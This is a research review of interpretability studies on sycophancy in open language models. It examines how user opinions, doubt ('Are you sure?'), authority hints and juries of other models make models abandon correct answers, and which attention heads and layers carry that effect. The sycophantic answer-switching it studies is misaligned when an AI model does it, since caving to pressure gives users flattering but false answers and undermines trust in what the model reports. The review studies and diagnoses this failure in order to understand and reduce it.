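The patching experiment confirms that the plain and pressured runs end in different states, but it doesn't show where the opinion took effect. Moving the state at layer 32 from the plain run into the pressured run reduced Llama-3.1-8B's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement in the plain run to 47%. But the model has only 32 layers, and the state at the end of the last one already determines the answer, so swapping it mostly replaces one run's answer with the other's. The 47% also roughly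 matches the model's agreement rate in ordinary pressured runs where the user claimed some level of expertise (46% to 49%).

### Separating the opinion from the answer

Chen and colleagues separated the two with the comparison described earlier, in which two options swap letters and nobody states an opinion. In one of their examples, the right answer is (D) Helium and the user claims it is (B) Hydrogen. The model's answer changes from D to B both when it agrees with the user and when it correctly picks Helium under its new letter in the *label-swapped run*.

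The questions came from 15 MMLU subjects in the natural sciences, medicine and engineering. Every prompt ended with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token had to be a letter. For 32.8% of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reliably answered correctly on its own, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed its answer. The analysis covers only those questions.

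In the plain run, the logit lens gave the right answer a probability of 0.23 at layer 16, still near chance, and more than 0.4 at layer 17. In the pressured run, the probability of the user's answer rose after the same layer. The model therefore begins to retrieve an answer in a readable form at layer 17.

Chen and colleagues then patched the whole residual stream at the final position of the plain run into the other two runs, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect after that, so until then the final position held nothing that determined which letter was right. In the pressured run, patching began to restore the right answer at around layer 12. Something that later pushed the model towards Hydrogen had therefore reached the final position about five layers before the model retrieved any answer.

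Patching individual heads showed which ones were responsible. Before layer 17, a head's effect in the pressured run was only weakly correlated with its effect in the label-swapped run (0.26). Some of these early heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, and Chen and colleagues call them *opinion heads*. From layer 17 on, the effects in the two runs were strongly correlated (0.85), and these later heads are the *answer retrieval heads*. The model therefore retrieves Hydrogen in the pressured run through largely the same heads it uses to retrieve Helium in the label-swapped run, as it must if the user's opinion redirects retrieval.

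Probing the heads' outputs gave results consistent with this. A probe on the opinion heads could decode the user's answer in the pressured run, but it could not decode the right answer well in either run. A probe on the retrieval heads could decode the right answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the pressured run.

Chen and colleagues repeated the head experiments in two other models. The table shows how often the models still agreed after the researchers restored the strongest opinion heads to their plain-run outputs. The starting rate was 100% because the researchers had kept only questions on which the model gave in. The table also shows the largest effects of silencing any one head.

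| Model | Heads restored | Agreement afterwards | Largest gain in pressured accuracy from silencing one head | Largest loss in plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

A few attention heads account for most of the opinion's influence in Llama, but the influence is spread more widely in the other two models. In Gemma, reaching 13.1% required restoring 20 heads.

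These interventions can't rule out failed inhibition, because removing what pulls the model toward the user's answer would restore the correct one under that explanation too. The retrieval heads provide a better test. If only inhibition had failed, they would still retrieve Helium in the pressured run, while another part of the model added support for Hydrogen. The probes suggest that they retrieve Hydrogen.

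### What the opinion heads pass on

To check whether the early heads were responding to something trivial, such as the letter B appearing twice, Chen and colleagues tried three other kinds of prompt. The first used open trivia questions without lettered options. In the second, the model answered correctly and the user then objected and proposed a different answer. In the third, the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". For each kind of prompt, 8 of the 10 strongest early heads in Llama were the same as before. The effects of all early heads correlated with their original effects at 0.85, 0.73 and 0.86, in that order. With content-free pushback, only 4 of the 10 strongest heads matched.

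The description test makes simple copying unlikely, and so does a direct check for *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. None of Llama's ten opinion heads met both of the usual criteria for an induction head.

Opinion heads seem to carry something closer to a pointer than an answer. Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one trivia question, inserted it into an unrelated one, and measured how much more probable the first question's wrong answer became. Retrieval heads raised it substantially, while opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. A weaker effect is what we would expect from a pointer such as "the answer the user named", which would lose its meaning in a new prompt, unlike an answer such as "Hydrogen". The result doesn't prove that these heads carry a pointer, because an early head's output passes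 through more layers, which may also fail to use an out-of-place answer.

Chat training strengthens the opinion heads but doesn't create them. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before chat training, 7 of the 10 strongest early heads and 9 of the 10 strongest late heads were the same as in the chat version. The chat model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The figures for the late heads were almost identical (0.118 and 0.117). Training seems to have made the model more responsive to opinions without changing how it retrieves answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo, who studied pressure from other models, found the same substitution of wrong answers for right ones in base models from four families. They located the effect in layers 14 to 18 and attributed it to attention, with a negligible contribution from MLP layers.

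The label-swapped run requires lettered options, which leaves a gap in the evidence. In a multiple-choice question, Canberra and Sydney are both in the prompt and the model only has to select one, whereas in an open question it has to recall Canberra from its weights. The trivia experiment shows that the same heads carry the opinion in open questions, but it is weaker evidence that the components that would have recalled Canberra produce Sydney instead.

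### The same head, looking at another option

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing the redirection itself. In its prompts, the user says they will argue for the answer they believe, then gives a short argument for a wrong option, appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. Although a system message told the models to put factual accuracy above agreeing with the user, the arguments made them answer wrongly on questions they had answered correctly before. This happened in 34% of cases for Gemma-3-12B and 63% for OLMo-2-7B, with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B in between. Because an argument is a stronger push than a bare opinion, some of the effect may be persuasion rather than deference.

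In Llama-3-8B, restoring the output of head 24 in layer 17 to its value without the argument raised the right option's probability by an average of 47.3 percentage points. Restoring the next most effective head raised it by 12.0 points. Chen and colleagues found that retrieval starts at the same layer in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

An attention head's attention pattern determines which earlier tokens it reads, and its weights separately determine what it writes based on them. Sun and colleagues restored only the pattern, leaving everything the head could read as it was under pressure. The right option's probability still rose by 42.1 points, so most of the change came from which tokens the head attended to. The head does little more than copy the identity of whichever option it attends to.

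Sun and colleagues reduced the head's outputs to the three dimensions with the most variation. The outputs formed four clusters, one for each letter, arranged like the corners of a triangular pyramid. When the user's argument failed, the output stayed in the right answer's cluster, and when it succeeded, the output jumped to the cluster for the option the user had argued for.

This result separates the accounts better than a change in the final answer could. If pressure damped the accuracy pathway, the output should shrink away from the right answer's corner without reaching another. If only inhibition had failed, the output should stay at the right answer's corner while other components promoted the wrong answer. A working retrieval head with the wrong target would be expected to produce a clean jump. However, the study kept only prompts in which the model's chosen option was at least 10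 percentage points more probable than any other, both with and without the argument, so less decisive examples might look more gradual.

Sun and colleagues found a single direction in the options' vectors that largely determines which option the head attends to. The head attends more to options that score high on this direction. They removed the direction from all the tokens and then added a large amount of it to one chosen option. Llama then selected that option in 56% of cases, and the other three models did so in 76% to 90%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

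They traced the feature back to earlier heads by editing the arguments. In an argument for Columbus as the answer, for instance, they changed "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" to "A person was a skilled navigator". They then took the outputs of eight earlier heads that read the argument in the original version and inserted them into the edited one. In Llama, this reproduced 72% of the difference in the right answer's probability between the two versions. In Gemma, it reproduced only 12%, although the reverse swap, from the edited version into the original, recovered 63%. The chain from argument to answer is therefore more complete in some models than in others.

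### Two routes to the same heads

Chen and colleagues found the opinion at the final position, while Sun and colleagues found the effect of the argument at the options. The order of the text within the prompts may explain the difference, because attention heads copy only from earlier tokens. Sun and colleagues placed the argument before the options, so it could change the options' vectors. In the second-turn prompts used by Chen and colleagues, the user objects after the options have appeared, so the objection could not change those vectors.

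An argument before the options and an opinion after them can both redirect the same kind of attention head. The head's attention to an option depends on how well a *query*, computed from the final position, matches a *key*, computed from the option. An argument that comes first can change Sydney's key so that it matches the query better. An opinion that comes last can only change the query, so that it matches a different key. This is an inference from the two studies' designs, since neither compared the two orders.

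*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it raised sycophancy in all five models tested, by 2.6 to 9.9 percentage points. Those rates don't show whether the query route is more powerful or the models give more weight to recent text.

### Does authority matter?

If a pointer to the user's answer redirects the search, a more credible speaker might produce a stronger pointer. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three models on questions from US medical licensing exams, each followed by a hint that a person of a stated rank "thinks the answer is B". On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in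 Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

The effect of expertise looks more like a single large step than the graded response the paper describes. First-year students, third-year students and chief residents all had fairly weak effects, while the physician had a much stronger one. A chief resident is already a qualified doctor, so the models may be reacting more to the phrase "board-certified" than to how much medicine each person is likely to know.

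Wang and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that claimed expertise hardly matters. In their main experiment, users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts. They report that the claimed level changed agreement by no more than 4.4% in any model, though their full results show a spread of 7.2 points for Pythia-6.9B. In Llama, the internal states for the three levels also largely overlapped.

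Joswin and colleagues offer several explanations for the disagreement. Their hints used recognised professional titles, matched the speaker to the subject, and reported a third person's opinion. Wang and colleagues used general descriptions of skill, which according to Joswin and colleagues they paired with subjects at random, and had users describe themselves. Wang and colleagues also ran a third-person version, and their results support at least the explanation that it matters whether the opinion comes from the user or a third person. The table shows how often each model agreed with the wrong opinion.

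| Model | "I am a beginner" | "I am an expert" | A beginner believes | An expert believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 65.0% | 64.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 51.3% | 58.5% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

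In the four instruction-tuned models (the top four rows), a third-person expert swayed the model 6 to 11 points more often than a third-person beginner. Self-declared expertise made no such difference, so the claim that authority doesn't matter holds for users describing themselves but not for reports about other people. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that models follow a credible outside source more than the user's own belief.

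An effect of 6 to 11 points is still far smaller than the one Joswin and colleagues found. Professional titles and matched subjects may account for the rest of the difference. Placing the hint after the question probably raised agreement overall, but that alone can't explain the gap between the physician and the student, because both hints came after the question.

### Was the right answer erased?

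Joswin and colleagues also looked inside the models. Under the physician's hint, the hinted answer took a lasting lead at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, the same layers where Chen and colleagues found answer retrieval starting in those models. The hinted answer therefore takes the lead when the model starts retrieving an answer, not some layers later, when there would be a finished answer to overwrite.

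They interpret this as the hint having "actively erased" the right answer. They trained four-way probes on runs without a hint to identify the right letter, then applied them to runs with a hint. On questions where the physician changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy dropped to about 5% after the critical layer, far below the 25% expected from guessing. But as with Kumarappan and Mujoo's similar probe, stronger evidence for the hinted letter could produce this result even if the evidence for the right letter was intact.

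The probes may have detected the letter the model was about to output rather than the correct answer. The two are the same when a model answers correctly, so a probe trained on such runs can succeed by detecting the upcoming output. On the hinted runs, such a probe would give the wrong letter because the model was about to output it. Joswin and colleagues add that the hinted answer now occupies the same subspace in which the probes had learned to find the right one, which is what redirected retrieval predicts.

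Their statement that the probes' accuracy fell "from above 0.9" would favour suppression if taken literally. If accuracy was that high in the hinted runs before the critical layer, the final position held the right answer in some form and then lost it. But when Chen and colleagues patched the final position in the label-swapped run, they found nothing before that layer that influenced which answer the model gave. For both to be true, the model would have to have held the right answer there without using it.

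Joswin and colleagues tested causation by subtracting the final position's state without a hint from its state with the physician's hint, and adding the difference to the run without a hint at the critical layer. This changed 63–82% of the answers to the hinted one. Adding the difference back for the same question reproduces the hinted state exactly:

*h*(no hint) + [*h*(physician) − *h*(no hint)] = *h*(physician)

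The intervention is therefore ordinary activation patching of the whole state. It shows that most of the hint's influence has reached the final position by the time retrieval begins, again in line with Chen and colleagues. The answers that didn't change may have depended on later heads attending directly to the hint, which the patched prompt lacked.

Averaging the differences over all questions produced a vector that changed at most 7% of answers, no more than a random vector did. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on the content of each question. A simpler possibility is that the hints named different letters, so averaging cancelled out the part that encodes which letter to choose. Averaging separately over hints naming A, B, C and D would test this.

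An example of written reasoning is also evidence against the idea that the hint erases knowledge. Asked about a diabetic patient's urine, Gemma-2-9B worked out the correct pattern, including low bicarbonate, both with and without the physician's hint. With the hint, it then chose the option that listed high bicarbonate. The model still had the knowledge it needed but matched it to the wrong letter. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

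### A kind of suppression or a third mechanism

Redirection reduces support for the right answer because the retrieval heads attend less to that answer. If "suppression" means any process by which pressure reduces the accuracy pathway's support for Canberra, then redirection is a form of suppression, and Wang and colleagues' wording is defensible.

The narrower definition used here requires a component that acts against Canberra, and none of these experiments found one for stated opinions. The two mechanisms also predict different wrong answers. If pressure only weakened the right answer, the model would give its own second choice. Wang and colleagues picked the user's wrong answer at random from three, so it would match the model's second choice about a third of the time. All seven models agreed with the user more often than that. When the user claimed to be a beginner, Llama chose the user's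 wrong option on 48.7% of questions and one of the other two wrong options on 9.6%.

Redirected retrieval explains both why the model loses the right answer and why it chooses the wrong one. Suppression could still occur alongside a separate pull towards the user's answer, but that account needs two mechanisms and doesn't explain why the head studied by Sun and colleagues moves cleanly from one option to the other.

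Redirection doesn't explain why a model sometimes resists a wrong opinion. On two thirds of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B reliably answered correctly, none of the three wrong opinions changed its answer, and Chen and colleagues didn't examine those cases. Sun and colleagues did include arguments that failed to change the answer, and found that the retrieval head stayed on the right option, but that finding doesn't explain why it stayed there. An error signal like the one Pandey reported might weaken the opinion before it reaches the retrieval heads. Redirection would then be how the answer changes, and a failure of inhibition would be why it changes on some questions and not on others. Measuring the opinion heads on the questions where Llama's answer didn't change would help to test this. If they carry the user's answer just as strongly there, something later in the model must be blocking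 its effect.

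## Evidence that pressure suppresses the correct answer

Redirected retrieval can't easily explain why a model abandons the correct answer, Canberra, when the user only asks "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues propose that certain attention heads suppress the original answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo make a similar claim about pressure from other AI models. Both found internal changes under pressure, but neither showed that any component lowers the correct answer's own logit, as active suppression requires.

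### Heads that respond to doubt

In the pushback experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model first answers an MMLU question correctly. The user then replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model switches to another option. In a comparison set, the user objects in the same way but also proposes a wrong answer. For each attention head, the researchers took its output just before the model's first answer and inserted it just before the second answer. They measured how much of the right answer's margin over the new answer this restored.

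In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the early heads' effects under doubt correlated at only 0.27 with their effects under a stated opinion, and the two conditions shared only 4 of their 10 strongest heads. By comparison, the effects under different ways of stating an opinion correlated at 0.73 to 0.86. Doubt therefore seems to act through a largely different set of heads. Mistral-7B showed a similar difference. Under doubt, Llama abandoned its correct answer on 38.6% of the questions it reliably answered correctly, Mistral on 10.7%, and Gemma-2-9B on only 0.8%. This left 12 examples for Gemma, too few to analyse.

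Some attention heads helped produce the correct answer when the user proposed a different one but worked against it when the user only expressed doubt. Probes showed that several of these heads carried the original correct answer in the second turn. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads carry this answer in order to suppress it.

A probe can't show whether a head raises or lowers the score of the answer it carries, but patching gives some evidence. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs, the correct answer regained some of its margin, so the heads had been reducing it. They could have done this by lowering Canberra's score or by raising the score of the answer that replaced it.

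The user's doubt may not have triggered these heads. The first-turn prompt lacked both the doubt and the model's own first answer, so heads that only counteract repetition could have produced the same result. Patching from a second turn with a neutral request instead of the doubt would test this.

### Measuring what a head writes

*Direct logit attribution*, which measures a head's output along an answer's stored direction, could supply much of the missing evidence by showing which answers a head lowers and when. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids. When a digit already appeared in a column, certain heads lowered its logit for every cell of that column and slightly raised it in neighbouring columns. Mean ablation of one such head gave a suppression effect of 1.43 logits in the columns it covers, compared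 with −0.17 in a control.

Chen and colleagues used direct logit attribution to test whether their opinion heads copy words, but they don't report it for the heads that respond to doubt. Direct logit attribution might not be enough for those heads, because they act before retrieval starts at layer 17 and may lower Canberra's score only by changing what later components do. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, describes heads in a Gemma model that contributed nothing directly to the answer. Ablating them still changed the answer's lead, because they acted through later MLP layers. Ablating the heads that respond to doubt after pushback would capture both direct and indirect effects.

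### Steering a model to resist doubt

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of doubt with free-form answers. They asked two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. After each answer the user replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and another model graded the answers given before and after this reply. Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

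The researchers trained probes to separate dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. That figure may partly reflect wording, because the labelled dialogues include the model's second reply, which often opens with an apology when the model gives in. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, where simple features of the text would be enough to separate the dialogues. Only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, supported accurate probes.

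While Gemma wrote its second answer, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology. The 32 heads with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. This pattern is consistent with heads that suppress the original answer, but also with heads that pass the user's disagreement on to whatever produces agreement.

Steering provides causal evidence. Genadi and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected components away from the direction their probes associated with giving in. The table shows the percentage of correct first answers that each model then abandoned.

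| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the attention heads worked best in both models, although steering in a random direction produced 9 of the 26.7 points of improvement in Llama. The method's effect varied on other sets of questions. In Gemma, the rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

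The reported accuracies imply that steering had different effects in the two models. Llama's accuracy after the doubt rose from 37.2% to 49.3% because the model kept more of its right answers. Gemma's rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, but only about 5 of those 11 points came from keeping right answers. The other 6 came from correcting wrong first answers. If steering had only disabled a suppressor of the original answer, Gemma should have kept its wrong answers more often too.

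Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a direction that earlier researchers had linked to truthful answers. Its first and second answers both became more accurate, but it abandoned right answers as often as before. This counts against the idea that the model gives in because a general truth signal is too weak, since strengthening that signal should have made it give in less often. It doesn't show that the model suppresses its answer, because steering away from the "giving in" direction could either weaken heads that act against the original answer or strengthen resistance to the doubt.

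Doubt also changes wrong answers, which any account has to explain. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a formula for the overall effect. If *A* is the share of first answers that are right, *L* the share of right answers that doubt makes wrong, and *C* the share of wrong answers that it makes right, accuracy changes by

(1 − *A*)*C* − *AL*

Doubt therefore raises accuracy whenever *A* is below *C*/(*C* + *L*). For Qwen3-4B on ARC, with room to write a full reply, this threshold was 93.2% and the model's first-answer accuracy was 85.9%, so doubt helped. At that threshold, a wrong answer was about 14 times as likely to be corrected as a right one was to be spoiled. For OLMo-2-7B the ratio was about 3, and doubt had little overall effect. A mechanism that lowered the model's first answer by a fixed amount could produce such ratios only if right answers started with much larger leads than wrong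 ones. In Tran's counts for Qwen2.5-7B, a bare challenge spoiled far more answers than it corrected, so the effect of doubt depends heavily on the model and the setting.

### A jury of other models

Kumarappan and Mujoo studied a different kind of pressure, arguments from other models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions from MMLU and kept only those on which it gave the right answer a probability above 0.8 without this pressure. They then added short arguments by three other open models to the prompt, all for the same wrong option. This prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", so the model had to continue with a letter.

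Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the same arguments in the user's message, as the model's own earlier replies, or as output from a software tool. They also prepared a deliberately weak, almost nonsensical version of them. The table shows how often the model gave in.

| How the wrong answer appears | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, as tool output | 98.0% | 99.75% |
| Three models, as the model's own earlier replies | 97.75% | 93.0% |
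| Three unnamed perspectives, with a line saying all agree | 81.0% | 45.5% |
| Three named models, with a line saying all agree | 75.75% | 30.25% |
| Three unnamed perspectives, without that line | 35.75% | 10.25% |
| One insistent user, no arguments | 44.0% | – |

These percentages come from the model's internal states rather than its replies. Kumarappan and Mujoo counted a question as lost if the state at layer 25 was closer to the average state for the wrong letter than to the average for the right one.

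Adding a claim of consensus to the unnamed perspectives raised the rate by 45 points, while naming the models added nothing. The claim had less effect when it was implausible. When the prompt showed three sources, "3 out of 3 sources" gave a rate of 82.25%, but "100 out of 100 sources" gave only 64.75%.

The figures for strong arguments may be too low, because the jury models sometimes argued for the right answer by mistake. An AI judge found this in 16.6% of the arguments. Excluding the affected questions raised the rate for three models from 75.75% to 85.2%.

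### Where the answer changes

To locate the change, Kumarappan and Mujoo patched the final position's state from the plain run into the run with three named models. Pressure had lowered the right answer's average probability by 76.4 percentage points. Patching at layers 10 to 12 restored none of this loss. Patching restored 28.9 points at layer 14, 66.8 points at layer 16, and about 97% of the loss from layer 18 onwards. Mistral-7B showed the same rise between layers 14 and 18.

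The near-complete recovery after layer 18 is expected, because a late patch mostly copies over the plain run's answer. The start of the rise at layer 14 is more informative, because it falls between layer 12, where Chen and colleagues first detected the influence of a stated opinion in the same model, and layer 17, where retrieval begins.

Restoring only the attention output recovered 23.0 points at layer 14 and 54.7 at layer 17, while restoring MLP output did not help at either layer. The large effect at layer 17 is what we would expect if retrieval were redirected. The head that Sun, Kong and colleagues found switching from one option to another is also in layer 17, in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

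Kumarappan and Mujoo instead suggest that attention heads at layers 14 and 17 attend to the claim of consensus and suppress the model's reasoning. But they restored each layer's attention as a whole, not individual heads, and measured the right answer's probability, which would fall whether the heads suppressed the right answer or promoted the wrong one.

Their probe results fit redirection at least as well as suppression. Four-way probes trained on plain runs identified the right answer in 18.75% of cases with the named jury, and in 1.5% when the jury's text appeared as the model's own replies, compared with 25% expected by chance. As with other four-way probes, accuracy can fall this low without any loss of evidence for the right letter. Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the result as "directional substitution rather than suppression", and base their claim of suppression on a separate experiment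 with individual features.

### Resetting the features that changed

Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder at layer 19 and found that pressure weakened some features and strengthened others. Most of the weakened features normally respond to humanities questions. The one that changed most fell from an average of 2.39 in the plain run to 1.23 with the named jury. Some of the strengthened features respond to claims of consensus.

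On 50 questions, the researchers reset up to 100 of the most affected features to their average values in runs without pressure. In another experiment, they subtracted the average difference between states with and without pressure at layer 25. The table shows the changes in probability in percentage points.

| Intervention | Jury's wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reset strengthened features, layer 19 | −2.3 | +0.3 |
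| Reset weakened features, layer 19 | −15.6 | +1.8 |
| Reset both kinds, layer 19 | −21.9 | +3.5 |
| Subtract the average difference, layer 25 | −32.5 | +10.5 |

They conclude that pressure mainly suppresses features used in normal reasoning and doesn't activate a dedicated sycophancy circuit. The last column doesn't fit this conclusion well. If suppressing those features made the model lose the right answer, restoring them should bring it back, but most of the probability freed by restoring them went to the other two wrong options. Transplanting the plain run's whole state at a similar depth restored about 74 points, so that state contained what the model needed to answer correctly.

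The averages may explain the poor recovery. The right answer is A on some questions and D on others, so a feature's average over many plain runs contains little information about which letter is right on a particular question. Resetting features to those averages could weaken the jury's answer by making the state more like that of an ordinary humanities question, without identifying the right answer. The small recovery is therefore weak evidence against suppression, and the fall in the wrong answer is weak evidence for it. Resetting each feature to its value in the plain run of the *same* question would be a fairer test.

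Both interventions also came after layer 18, by which point the patching results show that the change is essentially complete. A consensus feature could turn the model towards the wrong answer at layers 14 to 17, and resetting it at layer 19 would then achieve little even if it had caused the whole change. The near-zero effect of resetting the strengthened features therefore can't rule out a circuit that pressure activates, which active suppression would require. Kumarappan and Mujoo also examined dictionaries for layers 15, 16 and 18, so they could repeat the resetting experiment in the layers where the answer changes.

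Some features may also have weakened because the answer changed. Of the 31 labelled features, 4 to 8 respond partly to a particular answer letter or subject. A feature that is active when D is correct would weaken whenever the model switched its answer from D to A, whatever the reason. Other features may have weakened because the jury's text made the prompt less like an ordinary exam question. Measuring the same features with a jury that argues for the right answer would test this.

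Tran found signs that some relevant knowledge survives when a model changes its answer. In one experiment, users challenged Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers and named wrong ones. Tran then measured the probability the model assigned to its current answer being true. When the model had switched to the wrong answer, this probability was on average 0.85 lower than for its original answer. So the model still had information that counted against its new answer. It may not have retrieved the correct answer, though, since a model can reject Sydney as Australia's capital without recalling Canberra.

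### One dissenting voice

Replacing one of the three wrong jurors with one that argued for the right answer made Llama give in far less often. The rate fell from 75.75% to 5.25% when the jury's text appeared in the user's message, from 97.75% to 24.5% when it appeared as the model's own earlier replies, and from 97.75% to 44.25% when it appeared as tool output.

Kumarappan and Mujoo used patching on 50 questions to test whether the dissenter acts at the same layers as the jury. They took the state at layers 14 to 18 from runs with a dissenter and inserted it into runs without one. The probability of the right answer rose from 0.176 to 0.599, about 73% of the gain from inserting the state from a plain run. The reverse swap lowered it from 0.842 to 0.595. They interpret this to mean that the dissenter keeps those layers in a nearly normal state.

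The dissenter could help without preventing suppression. The dissenter also names the right answer, so the prompt now mentions Canberra as well as Sydney, which would help the model answer correctly even if pressure only redirected retrieval. A dissenter who named the right answer without giving reasons provided 80–90% of the benefit. Part of the drop may also have come from removing the claim that all three models agree, which is false once one dissents.

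*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) supports the explanation that a dissenter helps by naming the correct answer. Across 23 models, one correct dissenter reduced conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16.0 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The study attributes this to what the dissenter says rather than to the break in unanimity. It also found that models under peer pressure mostly adopted the answer their peers had named. If pressure only suppressed the right answer, the models should have switched to their own second choices. Testing a dissenter who rejects the majority's answer without naming another would help separate these explanations.

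### What base models add

Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the base and chat versions of four model families under three kinds of jury pressure. The base version gave in at least as often as the chat version in 10 of the 12 comparisons, though it should resist better if chat training creates sycophancy. With Gemma-2-9B, a jury of three named models swayed the base version on 56.5% of questions and the chat version on about 15%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same text presented as the model's own replies swayed the base version on 92.0% of questions and the chat version on 37.9%. Both exceptions were in Mistral-7B, where the named jury swayed the base version on 58.2% of questions and the chat version on about 87%.

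They conclude that the vulnerability comes from pretraining and that later training partly corrects it. This could fit the failed-inhibition account if later training taught the model to inhibit agreement and pressure sometimes overcomes that inhibition. Pandey's training comparisons, in which removing the error signal mattered more after newer chat training, also point to this explanation. But later training could instead have made the model give in less often by reducing the pull of other models' answers or by making the model firmer in its own.

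Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, define a model's firmness as its *gap*, the lead of its own answer over the suggested one in log-probability, and a suggestion's influence as its *push*, the amount by which it reduces that lead. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A chat model with a larger gap than its base model may therefore change its answer less often, even if the push is the same for both.

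Requiring a probability above 0.8, as Kumarappan and Mujoo did, doesn't remove this difference. With only one competing answer, a probability of 0.81 is a lead of about 1.5 logits, while 0.999 is a lead of about 7. Comparing base and chat models that have equal leads would show whether training added resistance to pressure or only widened the lead.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five lineages, at successive stages of training. Every base model already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. This agrees with Kumarappan and Mujoo, whose jury also puts a claim in the prompt. But when the user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers. Every chat-trained version dropped its answers more often than its base model did, at every level of firmness.

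This split matches the two sets of heads that Chen and colleagues found. It also means evidence about where the response to a jury comes from doesn't apply to the response to doubt. If doubt activates a suppressor, chat training probably created or strengthened it, so researchers could look for heads that gain this effect during training.

Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues as finding that base models abandon their answers about half the time when challenged. That would contradict Yao and colleagues' own result, but the two findings probably don't conflict. In Genadi and colleagues' tables, "base" seems to mean the model without steering, and its profusely apologetic replies read like a chat model's.

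### How far a jury resembles a single user

Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested chat models with a single user who insists on a wrong answer and has "no patience for incorrect answers". The table compares this user's effect with the jury's in four models.

| Model | One insistent user | Three named models | Three models, as the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 75.8% | 97.8% |
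| Mistral-7B | 65.5% | 87.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.4% | 15.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8% | 8.3% | 43.2% |

A single user swayed Gemma far more often than a group of three named models did, but the group swayed Llama and Mistral more often than the user did. A model's resistance to one kind of pressure therefore poorly predicts its resistance to the other.

In Llama, the two kinds of pressure take effect at similar depths, at least on some questions. On 50 science questions that mostly require calculation, patching the run with the insistent user reached 90% of its full effect between layers 14 and 18. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that one circuit handles both. The overlap shows that the model settles its answer at the same depth in both cases, but different heads could change it there, as they do in Chen and colleagues' comparison of opinion and doubt.

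The user's insistence was also more effective on calculation questions (65.5%) than on humanities questions (44.0%), while the named jury was about equally effective on both. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that the model can check a user's claim against a stored fact more easily than against an answer it has to work out. Such a check would be a form of inhibition. But the model may have been less sure of the answers it had to calculate, and the calculation set had a lower minimum probability for including a question (0.7 instead of 0.8).

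A jury's answer is also closer to evidence than a user's bare opinion. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that conformity to a majority with credentials stayed high whatever standing the researchers gave the model, while the effect of a majority without credentials depended on that standing. It can be reasonable to consider who is speaking, so models may abandon some answers in front of a jury more from misplaced trust than from deference.

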